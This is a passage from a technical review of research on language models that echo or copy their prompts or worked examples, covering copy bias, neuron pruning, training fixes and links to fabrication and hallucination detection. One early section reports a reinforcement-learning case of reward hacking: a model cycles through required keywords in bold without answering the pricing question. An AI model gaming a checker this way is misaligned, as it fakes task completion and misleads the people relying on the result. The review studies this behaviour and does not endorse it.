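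A model can stop copying passages without solving the problem. In one example, the task was to find the three most frequent made-up words in a long text. The untrained model copied the text until it ran out of tokens. The model trained only for correct answers began sensibly, then repeated one word from the prompt until it also ran out. Its measured overlap was 0% because the prompt did not contain that word several times in a row. The model trained with the full reward answered correctly after 2,920 tokens.

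### Rewards that favour words from the prompt

Reinforcement learning can also unintentionally encourage models to repeat the prompt. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes models rewarded for meeting requirements that a program can check, such as including certain words. One prompt contained a problem about pricing flowers and required the reply to include "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The reply also had to meet a minimum length and contain highlighted sections. An overtrained model cycled through the five words in bold without mentioning the flowers.

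This is an unusually pure case of input copying. It fairly clearly arose because the program gave credit for the required words whether or not the reply solved the problem. The researchers reduced the copying by adding a second model that scored the overall quality of the reply. A reply that met the requirements earned a bonus if its quality score was high enough and lost half a point otherwise.

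A reward related to the prompt's wording does not always increase copying. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, a language model predicts the instruction from a response, and the reward is the word overlap between the predicted and real instructions. Restating the instruction in the response could make this prediction easier, so the researchers checked for restated instructions before and after training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model with this reward.

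| Type of repetition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, word for word | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Part of the prompt, word for word | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt | 34.3% | 35.3% |

Verbatim repetition fell, while paraphrasing barely changed. The researchers suggest that restating the instruction helps little because the guess still depends on the rest of the response. They measured both rates on IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts with unusual formatting requirements. Some of those requirements involve copying text, so the rates include an unknown amount of repetition that the prompts asked for.

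They also tested overlap directly as a guide to quality. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 responses to each instruction, and they picked the one that shared the most words with the instruction. On three of four benchmarks, these responses scored worse than a single response chosen without ranking. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, they scored 52.3, against 54.0 for a single response and 62.5 for responses ranked by the guessing method. The overlap score favours short responses, so brevity may explain part of the difference.

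### Training models to restate the question

Hao and colleagues found that restating a question at the start of the reasoning can help models solve mathematics problems. In their test on failed solutions, they cut each solution off halfway, inserted a phrase about looking back at the question, and let the model write the rest. The gain in accuracy therefore came from prompting models to reconsider the question, and did not require an exact copy of it.

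Their detector also identified restatements by meaning rather than by matching tokens. This helps explain why their reasoning models restated the question in more than 70% of cases, while the chat models tested by Okulska and colleagues rarely echoed a prompt.

Hao and colleagues also altered training data, fine-tuning models on two versions of the same worked solutions, one in which the reasoning began by restating the question and one without the restatement. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on GSM8K, which contains the same kind of problems as the training data, and on MathQA, a different collection.

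| Model | GSM8K, with restatement | GSM8K, without | MathQA, with restatement | MathQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 94.2% | 90.8% | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 90.3% | 53.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.2% | 80.5% | 34.8% | 31.4% |

Training examples that repeated the question improved accuracy in five of the six comparisons. Overlap between inputs and outputs can therefore help when the repeated text leads into a solution. Solutions with restatements averaged 175 tokens, compared with 136 for those without, so some of the gain might come from the additional text. The experiment did not measure unwanted copying, so it does not show whether these models became more likely to echo other kinds of prompt.

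### Evidence from larger and newer models

Evidence of whole-prompt echoes in the largest models is sparse. Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026) tested 126 model variants, including proprietary ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. It asked each model to count the items in a list such as "a, a, a" and lengthened the list until the model miscounted. Of 9,797 outputs, 501 did not contain a valid single number. These failures included prompt echoes, blank replies, stray formatting and unwanted reasoning.

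Echoes therefore made up at most about 5% of the outputs, on a test designed to push models until they fail. Dai and Fan think that once a model loses count, it also has trouble keeping to the requested format. If so, models echo the prompt because the task has become too hard, which is similar to one possible explanation for the copying in long-context reasoning.

Newer models can also fail to copy input when asked to. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings made up of two symbols exactly, or to turn a list of measurements into a Python list. All three often made mistakes, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs, although these easily fitted in the models' context windows.

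In one test, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the repeated blocks remained intact. Wen and colleagues argue that the models choose what to copy next by matching the last few tokens, as induction heads do, instead of tracking their position in the string. In a repetitive string, the same few tokens occur in many places, so the model can continue from the wrong one.

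If this is right, even large recent models still rely on something like the mechanism behind echoes in small ones. But this does not mean they copy when they shouldn't. These models had trouble copying when the task was to copy, and Qwen3-8B still made mistakes after the researchers fine-tuned it on copying strings.

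## Models that copy a worked example

People often put worked examples in a prompt to show a model what to do, which is called few-shot prompting. When the model works out the task from the prompt, with no change to its parameters, this is called in-context learning. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) describes a prompt in which New York maps to 2, Lyon maps to 1, and the model has to complete Florida. The numbers count vowels, so the answer is 3, but a model may just repeat the 2 or the 1 from the examples.

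An ordinary test score often can't show whether a model worked out its answer or copied it from an example. Suppose a prompt contains five labelled reviews, and positive and negative reviews are equally common. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the five has the right label for a sixth review. A model that repeats one of the five labels at random will be right half the time. Repeating the label of the most similar review should work better, because similar reviews tend to share a label. *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that examples chosen for their similarity to the question often already have the right label.

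*CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tests models on analysing simulated physics measurements, usually after showing them three solved cases. In preliminary tests, models sometimes gave the answer to a solved case, so the researchers made sure that the test question's answer differed from those of the examples.

### Copying the label of a similar example

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) noticed that models tend to repeat the label of the example that most resembles the question, and named this the copying effect. To measure it, they asked two models to classify customer reviews and included the review being classified among the examples, with either the right or the wrong label.

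| Label on the identical example | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gave that label | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) gave that label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

With ordinary labelled examples, GPT-J misclassified about 16% of these reviews, so the wrong label had a large effect. Whether following it was a mistake is debatable, since the prompt had given that label for that exact review. In a second experiment, closer to normal use, random labels did little harm when the examples were chosen at random, but much more when the examples were the ones most similar to the question.

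Copying was a practical problem for Lyu and colleagues, who wanted to build prompts by attaching random labels to unlabelled text. When they used the sentences most similar to the question, GPT-J averaged 58.5% on six datasets. When they replaced each sentence with the one next to it in the source text, and each label with a synonym, such as "good" for "great", the average rose to 65.8%, close to the 67.9% for examples with genuine labels. The labels were random in both versions, so reduced copying is the likely reason for the gain.

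*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) ran a similar test on newer models, including GPT-4o. It placed the item to be classified among the examples, with either the correct label or a random one. The paper treats a lower rate of copying random labels as better behaviour.

A model may repeat a label from the prompt for reasons other than copying the most similar example. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) notes that models also favour labels that are frequent in the prompt, appear near its end, or are common words. A test of copying has to distinguish between these causes and rule out that the model gave the label because it was correct.

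### Copy bias and neuron pruning

Ali and colleagues call a wrong answer a copying error if it matches the answer to one of the examples. Under this definition, most errors by three small models (GPT-2 Small, BLOOM-560M and OPT-1.3B) on three simple tasks were copying errors. The definition can also include wrong answers that match an example by chance, especially when there are few possible answers. In a two-label task whose examples include both labels, every wrong label is a copying error. This matters less for the three tasks they measured, such as forming plurals, where chance matches are unlikely.

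They suspected that a small set of neurons, the individual units within a layer, caused copying in all kinds of tasks. To find them, they collected vowel-counting prompts on which a model had copied, and compared the probability of the right answer with the total probability of the examples' answers:

ΔL = P(right answer) − Σ P(answers in the examples)

On these prompts, |ΔL| is the lead that the examples' answers have over the right one. The researchers then estimated how much each neuron contributed to that lead with a method called integrated gradients. They raised the neuron's value w from zero to its actual value ŵ in m = 20 steps and averaged the slope of |ΔL| along the way:

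Contribution = ŵ × (1/m) Σ ∂|ΔL|/∂w, evaluated at w = (r/m)ŵ for r = 1 to m

They averaged each neuron's contribution over many prompts, then switched off between 1% and 10% of the neurons in a single layer, starting with the largest contributors. They chose the layer and the percentage by testing on other vowel-counting prompts, then used the same pruned model for every other task. The table gives some of the results.

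| Model | Task | Examples in prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Change a letter to upper case | 1 | 24% | 53% |
| OPT-1.3B | Change a letter to lower case | 2 | 24% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small | Give the next letter | 4 | 46% | 68% |
| OPT-2.7B | Give the past tense | 4 | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-2 Small | Name a country's capital | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| BLOOM-560M | Name a landmark's continent | 4 | 66% | 63% |

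Pruning usually helped, and the occasional losses were small. The gains were largest on simple letter-manipulation tasks with only one or two examples. Performance on factual tasks improved less, perhaps because the models lacked the facts. The method also worked on Mamba, which does not use attention, and it improved Llama 2 and Llama 3 on two sentiment datasets and an object-counting task.

Pruning random neurons mostly made little difference, though in one case it raised GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 24% to 34%, about a third of the gain from targeted pruning. The researchers tried this control on only two tasks. Pruning neurons identified with a vowel-counting task also improved performance on unrelated tasks, which is good evidence that these models had a general tendency to copy, but the experiment does not show how training produced it.

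### A test that separates the copy from the rule

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues built prompts for which copying and following the rule give different answers. Each prompt shows how made-up words change with their meaning. For example, -il marks something small, -or something big, -um one thing and -nak many things. The model sees each ending on its own and then three of the four possible combinations:

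| Meaning | Size ending | Number ending | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one | -il | -um | gib-il-um |
| Small, many | -il | -nak | vok-il-nak |
| Big, one | -or | -um | zud-or-um |
| Big, many | -or | -nak | none |

The model must then give the form of "wug" that means big and many. Following the rule gives "wug-or-nak". The closest example is "zud-or-um", which also means big, and copying both of its endings gives "wug-or-um" instead. Every prompt has new words and endings, so memorised text doesn't help.

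The researchers used three measures. The first is the copy probability introduced earlier, which is the copied form's share of the two forms' combined probability. The second is how often the correct form ranks first among all four combinations of endings, where random guessing would give 25%. The third is how often the model writes the correct form when given no options.

### Which models copied

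The researchers tested 17 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Six gave the copy at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and the other three fell in between. The table shows some of these models.

| Model | Copy probability | Correct form ranked first | Correct form written | Copied form written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 86% | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% | 47% |
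| Qwen3 0.6B | 50% | 34% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21% | 69% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Size seems to matter within the Qwen families, where larger models had lower copy probabilities. But size alone does not decide the result, since Pythia 12B favoured the copy and the smaller Qwen3 1.7B favoured the rule.

Copy probability compares two forms, so it can be high even when a model is unlikely to write either. Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote the copy on only 7% of prompts. On 75%, it added a single ending and stopped.

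To find out which part of the prompt determined the answer, the researchers blocked the model from attending to a chosen word or ending while it answered. With the full prompt, Pythia 2.8B favoured the copy by about 8 to 1. When they hid the number ending of the nearest example, it favoured the correct form by about 13 to 1. Qwen3 8B's preference reversed when they hid the requested value ("many") instead. Models that copied therefore depended mainly on the nearest example, while those that followed the rule depended mainly on the request.

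No model in this test is close to the current frontier, but another experiment suggests that recent large models give worked examples less weight. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) put a wrong answer in the prompt for each of 500 questions and varied only the label that introduced it. GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 95.6% of the time when the label was "Instruction:", 72.4% with no label, and 11.4% when it was "Example:". For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 74.8%, 44.6% and 5.4%. The prompts did not include a similar solved problem for the models to copy, so the experiment does not show how they would do on the "wug" test.

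### When the change happens in pre-training

The developers of OLMo-2 7B released copies of the model saved during training, known as checkpoints. Yang and colleagues used them to date several abilities:

| What the model can do | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Begin its answer with the requested made-up word | 11 billion |
| Write combinations that the examples already show, half the time | 224 billion |
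| Be influenced more by the request than by the closest example's ending | 336 to 630 billion |
| Rank the correct new combination first more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| Write the correct new combination on 15% of prompts | about 3.6 trillion |

On a second set of prompts, accuracy passed chance later, at about 1.8 trillion tokens. In both cases, the request had become the stronger influence hundreds of billions of tokens before this was visible in the scores. A model that always ranks the copy first scores 0%, so a rise towards 25% at this stage can mean that the model is starting to use the request, though a score near 25% is easy to mistake for guessing.

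The researchers followed 17 training runs. Seven ended with accuracy above chance, and in each of those the request first became the stronger influence at or before the point where accuracy passed chance. In the other ten, the request never became the stronger influence lastingly. More text alone was not enough, because OLMoE still favoured the copy after 5 trillion tokens.

The order was less consistent than the OLMo-2 7B results suggest. In an older OLMo run, the balance of influence stayed near zero until after accuracy had improved. When the researchers replaced the endings with arbitrary codes, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy and its use of the request improved at about the same time.

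The change can also reverse. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer broke the sequence. OLMo 3 32B preferred the correct answer on 81% of problems after 2.17 trillion tokens, on none after 2.19 trillion, and on 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout training. Continuing a sequence is not quite copying, but the researchers saw similar swings when every example had the same answer and the model had only to repeat it. The prompts may exaggerate the problem, because 32 answers in numerical order are a strong hint that the order matters.

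### Continued training on different documents

Checkpoints show when a model changes but not which training text causes the change. Yang and colleagues therefore took a partly trained SmolLM2 1.7B, which still tended to copy, and trained it on another billion tokens. One version received only ordinary text. Others received real passages that define a term and later use it. In the last version, artificial documents replaced 3% of the text. Each document defined a set of endings and included questions about particular combinations, with answers. The words and endings differed from those in the test.

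| Further training | Copy probability | Correct form written |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | about 84% | 1.3% |
| Passages that define and later use a term | about 84% | 1.3% |
| 3% documents that define endings, then ask for them | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The artificial documents worked quickly. After training on 50 million tokens, only about 1.5 million of them from these documents, the model wrote the correct form on 56% of prompts. Its loss on ordinary text hardly changed.

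Training on definitions was not enough, plausibly because a model can often predict a term's later use by repeating the term, so such passages still reward copying. In the artificial documents, a model can predict the answer only by using the request to choose between endings.

Suppressing copying did not work either. In a smaller model with 360 million parameters, the researchers picked the ten attention heads that most favoured the copied answer and penalised them during training for attending to the closest example's ending. Their attention to that ending fell from about a third to less than 1%. Afterwards, the copy probability was about 56%, but the model never wrote the correct form. Ali and colleagues had more success with pruning, perhaps because their models could already do many of the tasks some of the time.

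Another comparison tested whether the training documents had to request combinations missing from their examples. In one set of documents, the requested combinations were missing. In the other, each one appeared on a different word in the same document, so a model could answer by copying the endings from that example. The 360-million-parameter model learned about equally well from both, writing the correct form on 71% and 84% of prompts in two runs with the first set, and on 65% and 77% with the second. Training therefore did not have to make all copying fail; it was enough for the request to determine which endings were right.

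### How far the improvement carries over

The artificial documents closely resembled the test. The improvement carried over to versions of the test with codes or real Quechua noun endings, but scores on five other tasks that required combining information from the prompt changed by no more than 3 percentage points. The researchers also gave similar training to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All five wrote the correct form on at least 91% of prompts, but OLMo-2 7B lost 17 to 22 points on a task that involves translating short commands into sequences of actions.

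A second kind of training used exercises that a language model had written from real documents. Each exercise defined a label, term or rule and then asked a question that required it. The researchers trained SmolLM2 1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and compared it with a version trained on the original documents. The exercises raised accuracy by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three classification datasets whose category names had been replaced with made-up symbols. They did not change the copy probability on the "wug" test.

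Each kind of practice therefore improved a particular use of the prompt without producing a general ability to avoid copying, so it is doubtful that training on one kind of counterexample would stop a chatbot from repeating its user's question.

### Training data as cause and cure

These experiments are better evidence about how to correct copying than about what causes it. They show that a small amount of suitable training text can shift a model's preference from the copy to the correct answer. But the models already preferred the copy when the experiments began, and nobody had varied the earlier training text that produced this preference. A lack of practice in using the request could explain it just as well as overlap could.

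Wen, Wu and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. They searched the pre-training data of OLMo 3 32B for text that had strengthened either correct answers or the continuation of number sequences, then trained an intermediate checkpoint further on one kind or the other. Each kind pushed the model steadily in the expected direction, while randomly chosen text left it alternating between the two behaviors. The experiment was small and preliminary, with a single test. Because the researchers selected the text by its effect, the result does not show what the selected texts had in common or whether they contained much repetition.

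*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) controlled the overlap more directly. It fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, with up to five translated sentences as examples in each training prompt. One version always used the examples most similar to the sentence to be translated, so their translations were likely to share words with the right answer. Another used random examples.

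To test for copying, the researchers shuffled the translations in the models' prompts so that each was paired with the wrong sentence. They then measured how closely the output matched a translation paired with an unrelated sentence. Models trained with similar examples scored higher than those trained with random ones, though the increase was mild. The measure is imperfect because the correct translation is among the shuffled ones, so a model that translates well without copying also gets a higher score. This flaw probably does not explain the difference, since the models trained with random examples relied more on what they had learned in training and still scored lower.

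The theory of spurious overlap predicts this result. If the examples in training always resemble the question, reusing their wording usually works, and training does little to teach the model to check whether an example is relevant. By contrast, models trained with random examples learned to ignore examples, and gained little even when the prompt contained a near-paraphrase of the sentence with its correct translation. The best results came from training on a mixture of prompts, some with only similar examples, some with only random ones, and some with one similar example among random ones. Models trained this way copied less than those trained only on similar examples, but could still use a relevant one.

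## Evidence on how copying relates to fabrication

Studies of answers based on a supplied document suggest that models that copy more fabricate less. This is plausible because fabricating means adding something false or unsupported, and a model that copies adds too little to its input. But these studies count words copied from a document that usually contains the answer, so they are much weaker evidence about models that repeat the question.

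### Copying and invention in RAGTruth

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models still invent things in this setting. The researchers gave six models from 2023 the same 989 everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages, and told them to answer only from the passages. Two human annotators then checked each answer and marked every run of words that the passages contradicted or didn't support. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained such a run.

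| Model | Answers with unsupported content | Unsupported runs per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 0.59 |

Long and colleagues measured how much each model copied from the passages when answering 839 of these questions. Models that copied more words, and in longer fragments, had fewer unsupported runs per 100 words.

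Long and colleagues' plot of six models is weak evidence that copying prevents fabrication. They judge the pattern from the plot and give no correlation coefficient. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fabricated far less than the other four models, but a more capable model might both quote better and fabricate less. Comparing answers from the same model would be a better test.

Part of the pattern also follows from the annotation rules. Niu and colleagues count a true statement as a hallucination if the passages do not mention it. Words copied from the passages are nearly always supported by them, so the more of an answer is copied, the less of it can be unsupported.

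A model can combine copied fragments into a false statement. In one RAGTruth example, the question is how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to a passage in the input, 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", joining two phrases from the passage into a claim that contradicts it.

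### Training models to copy from documents

Long and colleagues used the pattern as the basis for a training method called Copy-Paste. They began with three ways of prompting a model for answers that copy heavily:

- **CP-Order:** the model picks out relevant sentences word for word and puts them in a sensible order.
- **CP-Link:** the model does the same, but adds linking sentences of up to 15 words.
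- **CP-Refine:** the model writes an answer, and a second prompt has it review the draft. This continues for up to five rounds or until the answer reaches a copying score of 0.99.

The copying score combines coverage, the share of words in copied fragments, with density, which gives extra weight to long fragments:

score = 0.6 × coverage + min(density^0.25 / 4, 0.4)

The second term stops growing once density reaches about 6.6, so an answer can score 0.99 only if it takes at least 98% of its words from the document.

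CP-Refine gave the best balance of faithfulness and readability. With DeepSeek-V3, it raised the average score on two automatic faithfulness checks to 88.9, compared with 74.6 for ordinary answers with citations. Copied sentences pass such checks easily, because the checks measure only whether the document supports the answer.

To train smaller models, the researchers collected copied and ordinary answers to 365 questions. They filtered out poor answers and had a language model rank the rest. When a dataset supplied the correct answer, they added it to the end of the best copied response, and added wrong answers to the other copied responses. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

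L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, π is the model in training and π_ref is the same model before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.3, controls how much the difference counts. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

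The main test was FaithEval, which includes science questions paired with documents altered to support a false answer. A response counts as correct if it agrees with the document.

| Model | Best other method | Copy-Paste |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.1% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 92.6% |

These gains come partly from training on the same benchmark. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, though none of these were in the test. The gain for Llama 3.1 8B looks largest because none of the other methods tested on that model involved training.

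The results on unaltered documents matter more for ordinary use. Average accuracy on two other benchmarks with such documents rose from 90.3% to 95.7%, and one of those benchmarks was not used in training.

Copying contributed to the improvement but did not produce it alone. Llama 3.1 8B did worse when trained only on ordinary answers than when trained with the full method. When trained on the copied answers without the correct conclusions added, it often did little better than the untrained model.

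Other methods increase copying without further training. *LargePiG* (Sun, Si and colleagues, 2024) mixes a model's usual word probabilities with probabilities for words in the source, much as a pointer-generator does. It copies more when the model's prediction is still changing in its last layers, which tends to happen with names, places and dates.

### False documents, missing answers and copied questions

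Copying from a document makes answers more accurate only if the document is right. If a document says that undersea volcanoes cause the tides, a model trained with Copy-Paste should answer "undersea volcanoes", which would count as correct on FaithEval. That answer is false, but the model copied it rather than made it up.

A low score on FaithEval may therefore mean that a model detected the error in the document. The answers of GPT-4o, an older model, matched the false documents 47.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Long and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. This helps a user who wants the truth, but it is a fault when the user wants to know what a document says.

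The document also has to contain the answer. Long and colleagues assume that it does, and acknowledge that their method, Copy-Paste, may work poorly when it doesn't. The closest they come to testing this is with medical questions about research abstracts. On questions where experts had easily agreed on the answer, Copy-Paste raised the accuracy of two models by 11.4 and 7.8 percentage points. On questions where the experts had at first disagreed, usually because the evidence was unclear, the first model's accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the second's fell by 1.5.

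Questions that the document cannot answer would be a stricter test. The HalluRAG dataset includes some, but *LUMINA* (2025) used only its answerable questions to evaluate a hallucination detector.

Too much copying can also cause a response to leave out an answer that the document contains. A decoding method called CoCoLex made Llama 3 8B take about 99% of its words from the document. On one set of questions, its responses included the expected answer 37% of the time. With a plain instruction to rely on the document instead, the model took about 55% of its words from the document, but its responses included the expected answer 91% of the time. Long and colleagues call CoCoLex's behaviour "blind copying".

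A model that only repeats the question can pass a faithfulness check, because a question makes no claim. In RAGTruth, all four error types involve content that contradicts the source passages or goes beyond them. If a model were given a passage about the moon's gravity and a question about the tides, and only repeated the question, its reply would count as free of hallucination.

The relevance check in Copy-Paste might also miss an answer that repeats the question, because the check measures how similar the answer is to the question and would give the repetition a very high score. A benchmark needs a separate test of whether the response addresses the request, such as the one in FACTS Grounding.

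### Copying heads and faithful answers

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked inside Llama 2 7B for the source of unfaithful answers, using documents that were accurate and relevant. For each attention head, they measured how closely the answer matched the text that the head attended to. At each output token, they took the 10% of document tokens with the most attention and averaged the model's internal representations of them. They then compared this average, e, with the representation of the output token, x:

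E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the score was higher on average for faithful answers than for unfaithful ones. The gap tended to be larger in copying heads, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to, though the correlation was moderate (0.41).

The researchers also examined the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that seem to store much of what a model learned in training. In the later layers, these networks changed the model's predictions more when the answer was unfaithful.

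Two interventions supported this account. Adding noise to the copying heads' attention and amplifying the later feed-forward networks each made faithful answers less probable. The same changes to other heads and networks had less effect. When answers were unfaithful, the copying heads had usually found the relevant text, but the model lost the information before producing its answer.

Sun and colleagues then tried to correct answers as the model generated them. When an answer seemed likely to be unfaithful, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks. This reduced hallucination to some extent, based on an evaluation using GPT-4o.

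In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) also found a link between copying heads and faithful answers. They treat tokens as points on a graph, where the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention between them. They find the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. An answer's score is the total length of those links divided by the number of answer tokens. A token that gives 90% of its attention to one prompt token adds at most 0.1 to the total, while a token with no link stronger than 20% adds at least 0.8.

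Certain heads had higher scores for unfaithful answers, and many of these were among the model's 25 strongest copying heads. In unfaithful answers, these heads often attended to the first token of the text, as induction heads do when there is no earlier match.

The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector using only the four strongest copying heads scored 0.62 and 0.66 for two models on RAGTruth questions, and 0.89 and 0.77 on conversational questions about a passage. The *ReDeEP* detector scored only 0.54 for both models on the same RAGTruth questions, although its own paper reported about 0.75 for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth as a whole.

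These results are compatible with those of Okulska and colleagues, who almost eliminated prompt echoes in small chat models by switching off copying heads. A copying head carries text from the prompt to the answer whether or not the text is useful. Strong copying can therefore produce an echo when the prompt includes only a question, but when the prompt includes a document with the answer, weak copying can make fabrication more likely.

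Strengthening copying heads might therefore reduce fabrication in one setting and increase echoing in another. Sun and colleagues compared only how truthful the answers were and did not count echoes. Some evidence of the reverse trade-off comes from news summarisation, where a model invented a football match after Wilber and colleagues turned off its copying.

### Associations that lead to fabrication

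Fabrication, like input copying, can come from a spurious pattern in the training data, but the pattern is different. In input copying, the model learns that words from the input tend to recur in the output. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes fabrications that occur when a model learns that two things tend to occur together, such as a surname and a country.

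In one of their examples, the question asks which academic society elected a particular computer scientist in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. To see why, the researchers counted how often the relevant names appeared in the same Wikipedia articles:

J(a, b) = (articles that mention both a and b) / (articles that mention a or b)

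The phrase "computer scientist" had an association of 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one, while the scientist's own name had almost no association with either. The model seems to have relied on the profession instead of the person. The wrong society's name did not appear in the question, so the model fabricated it rather than copying it.

Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment to test whether the association caused the error, which a single example cannot show. They trained small models on biographies of invented people and varied how often a surname determined details such as the person's birthplace. They then asked the models about people from the training data and about new people with the same first names and surnames but different middle names. The stronger the association, the more often the models gave a new person the birthplace that went with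 the surname.

Training the models to say "I don't know" also became less effective as the associations grew stronger. The models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people, mostly because they refused more of the questions about known people. Models with about 1 billion parameters did no better than those with about 100 million.

Input copying and this kind of fabrication are both shortcuts, but reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. For example, removing copied sentences from a dataset would not remove the link between computer scientists and their best-known society. None of these studies varied both word overlap and entity associations, so they cannot show how the two interact.

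### Would current detectors catch a copied answer?

Some fabrication detectors look for signs that a model is unsure. Wang and colleagues found that these work poorly when an association is strong. In their experiment with invented people, some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information about birthplace, but most failed when a surname determined the birthplace 90% of the time.

The same pattern appeared in much larger models on short factual questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident and more consistent when their answers were strongly associated with the question, even when those answers were wrong. For two open models, most detectors, including some that read the model's internal state, did barely better than guessing on the most strongly associated answers.

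Suppose 99% of the people with a certain kind of surname in the training data were born in Russia, and a model predicts birthplace, coded as +1 for Russia and −1 for anywhere else. Its best prediction for a new person with such a surname is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If that person was born elsewhere, a detector that flags predictions below 0.9 will miss the error. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified class of models.

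A copied answer can look equally confident. In the earlier theoretical example of lock-in, a full copy had a total probability of about 1%, which for a 20-token copy is a geometric mean of 79% per token (0.01^(1/20)). Almost all the uncertainty is in the first two tokens, so a detector that averages over the answer could easily miss the copy, while one that uses the most uncertain token might catch it.

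Comparing several sampled answers should expose a copy that appears in one run out of a hundred. The comparison would not help when a model copies nearly every time, as Gemma 3n seemed to do on a few prompts.

Source-matching detectors have a more basic problem, because they treat similarity to the prompt as evidence of faithfulness. The method by Bazarova and colleagues should give a copied question a low score, which indicates faithfulness, because the question's tokens attend strongly to the prompt. *ReDeEP* compares the answer only with the retrieved document, so its result would depend on how closely the document resembles the question.

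None of these detector studies tests copied answers separately, and their usual datasets don't seem designed for it. For example, *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) evaluates its detector on RAGTruth and two other sets of answers based on retrieved text.

Using such detectors to choose between answers could even favour copied questions, because even a perfect detector of unsupported content would let every one through. Niu and colleagues tested this kind of selection with one answer from Llama 2 7B and one from Mistral 7B for each of 450 prompts across RAGTruth's three tasks. Keeping only answers in which their detector found no problem lowered the share with unsupported content from 52.4% to 19.3%.

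Overlap with the training data does not reliably predict fabrication. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, searched a 1.3-trillion-token training corpus for phrases from questions and answers. On its own, the frequency of these phrases predicted hallucination only weakly, and very common answers were often wrong. Combining frequency with the model's confidence usually improved prediction slightly. Any answer that did not match the reference counted as a hallucination, so the results mix copied answers with invented ones.

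The table compares input copying with the kind of fabrication that Wang and colleagues studied.

| | Input copying | Fabrication from associations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong words | The prompt | Associations learned in training |
| Training cause | Outputs that repeat words from their inputs | Names or topics that often occur together |
| Strongest evidence for the cause | Copies added to translation data | Surname patterns added to invented biographies |
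| What detects it | Comparing the answer with the question and checking that it adds what the user asked for | Checking claims against a reliable source; confidence measures if the association is weak |
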